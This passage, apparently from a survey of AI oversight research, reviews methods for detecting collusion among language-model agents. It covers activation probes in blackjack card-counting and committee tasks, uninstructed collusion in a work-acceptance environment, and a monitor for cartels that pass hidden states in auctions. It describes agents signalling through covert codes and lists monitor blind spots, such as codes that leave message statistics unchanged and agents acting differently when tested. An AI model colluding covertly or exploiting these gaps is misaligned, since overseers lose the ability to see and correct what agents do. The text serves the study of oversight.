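|---|---|---|---|---|
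| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

No method was best everywhere, and an overseer has to choose one before knowing which will work. At a strict false-positive rate of 1%, the best method on Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of the collusive office runs, although one method caught every blackjack case. In a larger group of eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the AUROCs for office work fell to between 0.45 and 0.64, while those for blackjack stayed at almost 1.

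The blackjack code could be detected from the text alone, so this result does not show that activations can reveal a code that leaves no trace there. Claude Sonnet 5, reading only the transcripts, separated all 20 collusive sessions from all 20 honest ones after seeing examples of similar card counting. When it instead saw examples from the committee discussions, which the probes had learned from, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive sessions and raised no false alarms. The probes' advantage was that they needed no examples of this kind of signalling.

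A test on actions would also have found some of the collusion. One colluder tracked the card count and signalled it to a partner, who bet more when the count was high. The correlation between the partner's bets and the count averaged 0.42, compared with about zero for every other group of players. It exceeded 0.5 in 11 of the 20 sessions. Because each session had only eight hands, the correlation would exceed 0.5 in roughly one session in ten even if the bets were unrelated to the count.

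In all of these tasks, the colluders' prompts contained instructions to collude, so the probe may detect the effect of those instructions rather than collusion itself. Rose and colleagues took precautions against this. For example, they gave all four agents the same final question, and a probe trained to separate two random groups of honest agents found no difference. But these checks cannot rule out the problem, because only the colluders had secret instructions.

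Results on collusion without instructions suggest that the concern is justified. In one environment, two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to be checked properly. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent's behavior as collusion in 229 of 480 episodes. Three of the five detection methods were no better than guessing, and the other two had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.73. It is also unclear whether the agents were colluding or just judging badly.

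A second experiment imitated the message board that OpenAI's agents used. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but only four agents in 1,152 runs posted a solution for others to use, and the probe came from a different model. So far, there is little evidence that probes trained on instructed collusion can reliably detect uninstructed collusion.

### When agents exchange activations

Agents can also communicate without writing anything, by passing one model's internal state directly into another model's input. This is faster than exchanging text, and it leaves no message in an ordinary log to reword. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for such channels and tests it in simulated auctions where a cartel of bidders tried to keep bids low.

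The monitor first checks whether the transmitted state is unusual compared with harmless ones. It then compares the receiver's bid probabilities with those from a matched run in which the platform blocked the state or replaced it with a harmless one:

influence = max(0, fall in the average bid) + 5 × D

D is the relative entropy between the two sets of bid probabilities, the same measure that Cachin uses for messages. It responds to any change in the probabilities, unlike the first term, which responds only to lower bids. A final stage searches for internal features that are rare in harmless communication.

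The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same model and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. Models represent information differently, so the mixed pairs needed an adapter to translate one model's states for the other. Kaur and colleagues fitted the adapters only on harmless exchanges.

These averages also count cartels that colluded in open text as positive cases, so they do not measure detection of the hidden channel alone. A separate test counted only hidden-state collusion as positive, using 25 to 100 bidders that all ran on one small model. The comparison with matched runs had an AUROC of 1.00 in every setting, while the other two stages scored between 0.50 and 0.67. Nearly all the useful evidence therefore came from the intervention.

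The attack was easy to detect because Kaur and colleagues had optimised a fixed signal in advance to make low bids more likely, and had told the receiver to infer the strategic intent of the state it was about to receive. The monitor also needs a matched run for every decision it checks. A platform that hosts the models can produce these runs, but an overseer with only a finished log cannot.

What an overseer can detect depends on the available access:

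| Access | What it can detect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Open agreements, and codes that make messages unusual | Misses codes that leave the messages' statistics unchanged |
| Messages, actions and shared inputs | Unexplained dependence, and gains at others' expense | Cannot tell a code from an unlogged shared input |
| Logged prompts and the same model | Whether an agent acts on a message's private wording | Misses codes that rely on meaning, and tacit collusion |
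| A working copy of the market | Tacit collusion, through forced price cuts | Agents may behave differently if they notice the test |
| Activations | Instructed collusion, including some that uses codes | Weak so far on uninstructed collusion |
| Activations and matched runs | Influence through hidden-state messages | Tested only on a fixed signal and a primed receiver |
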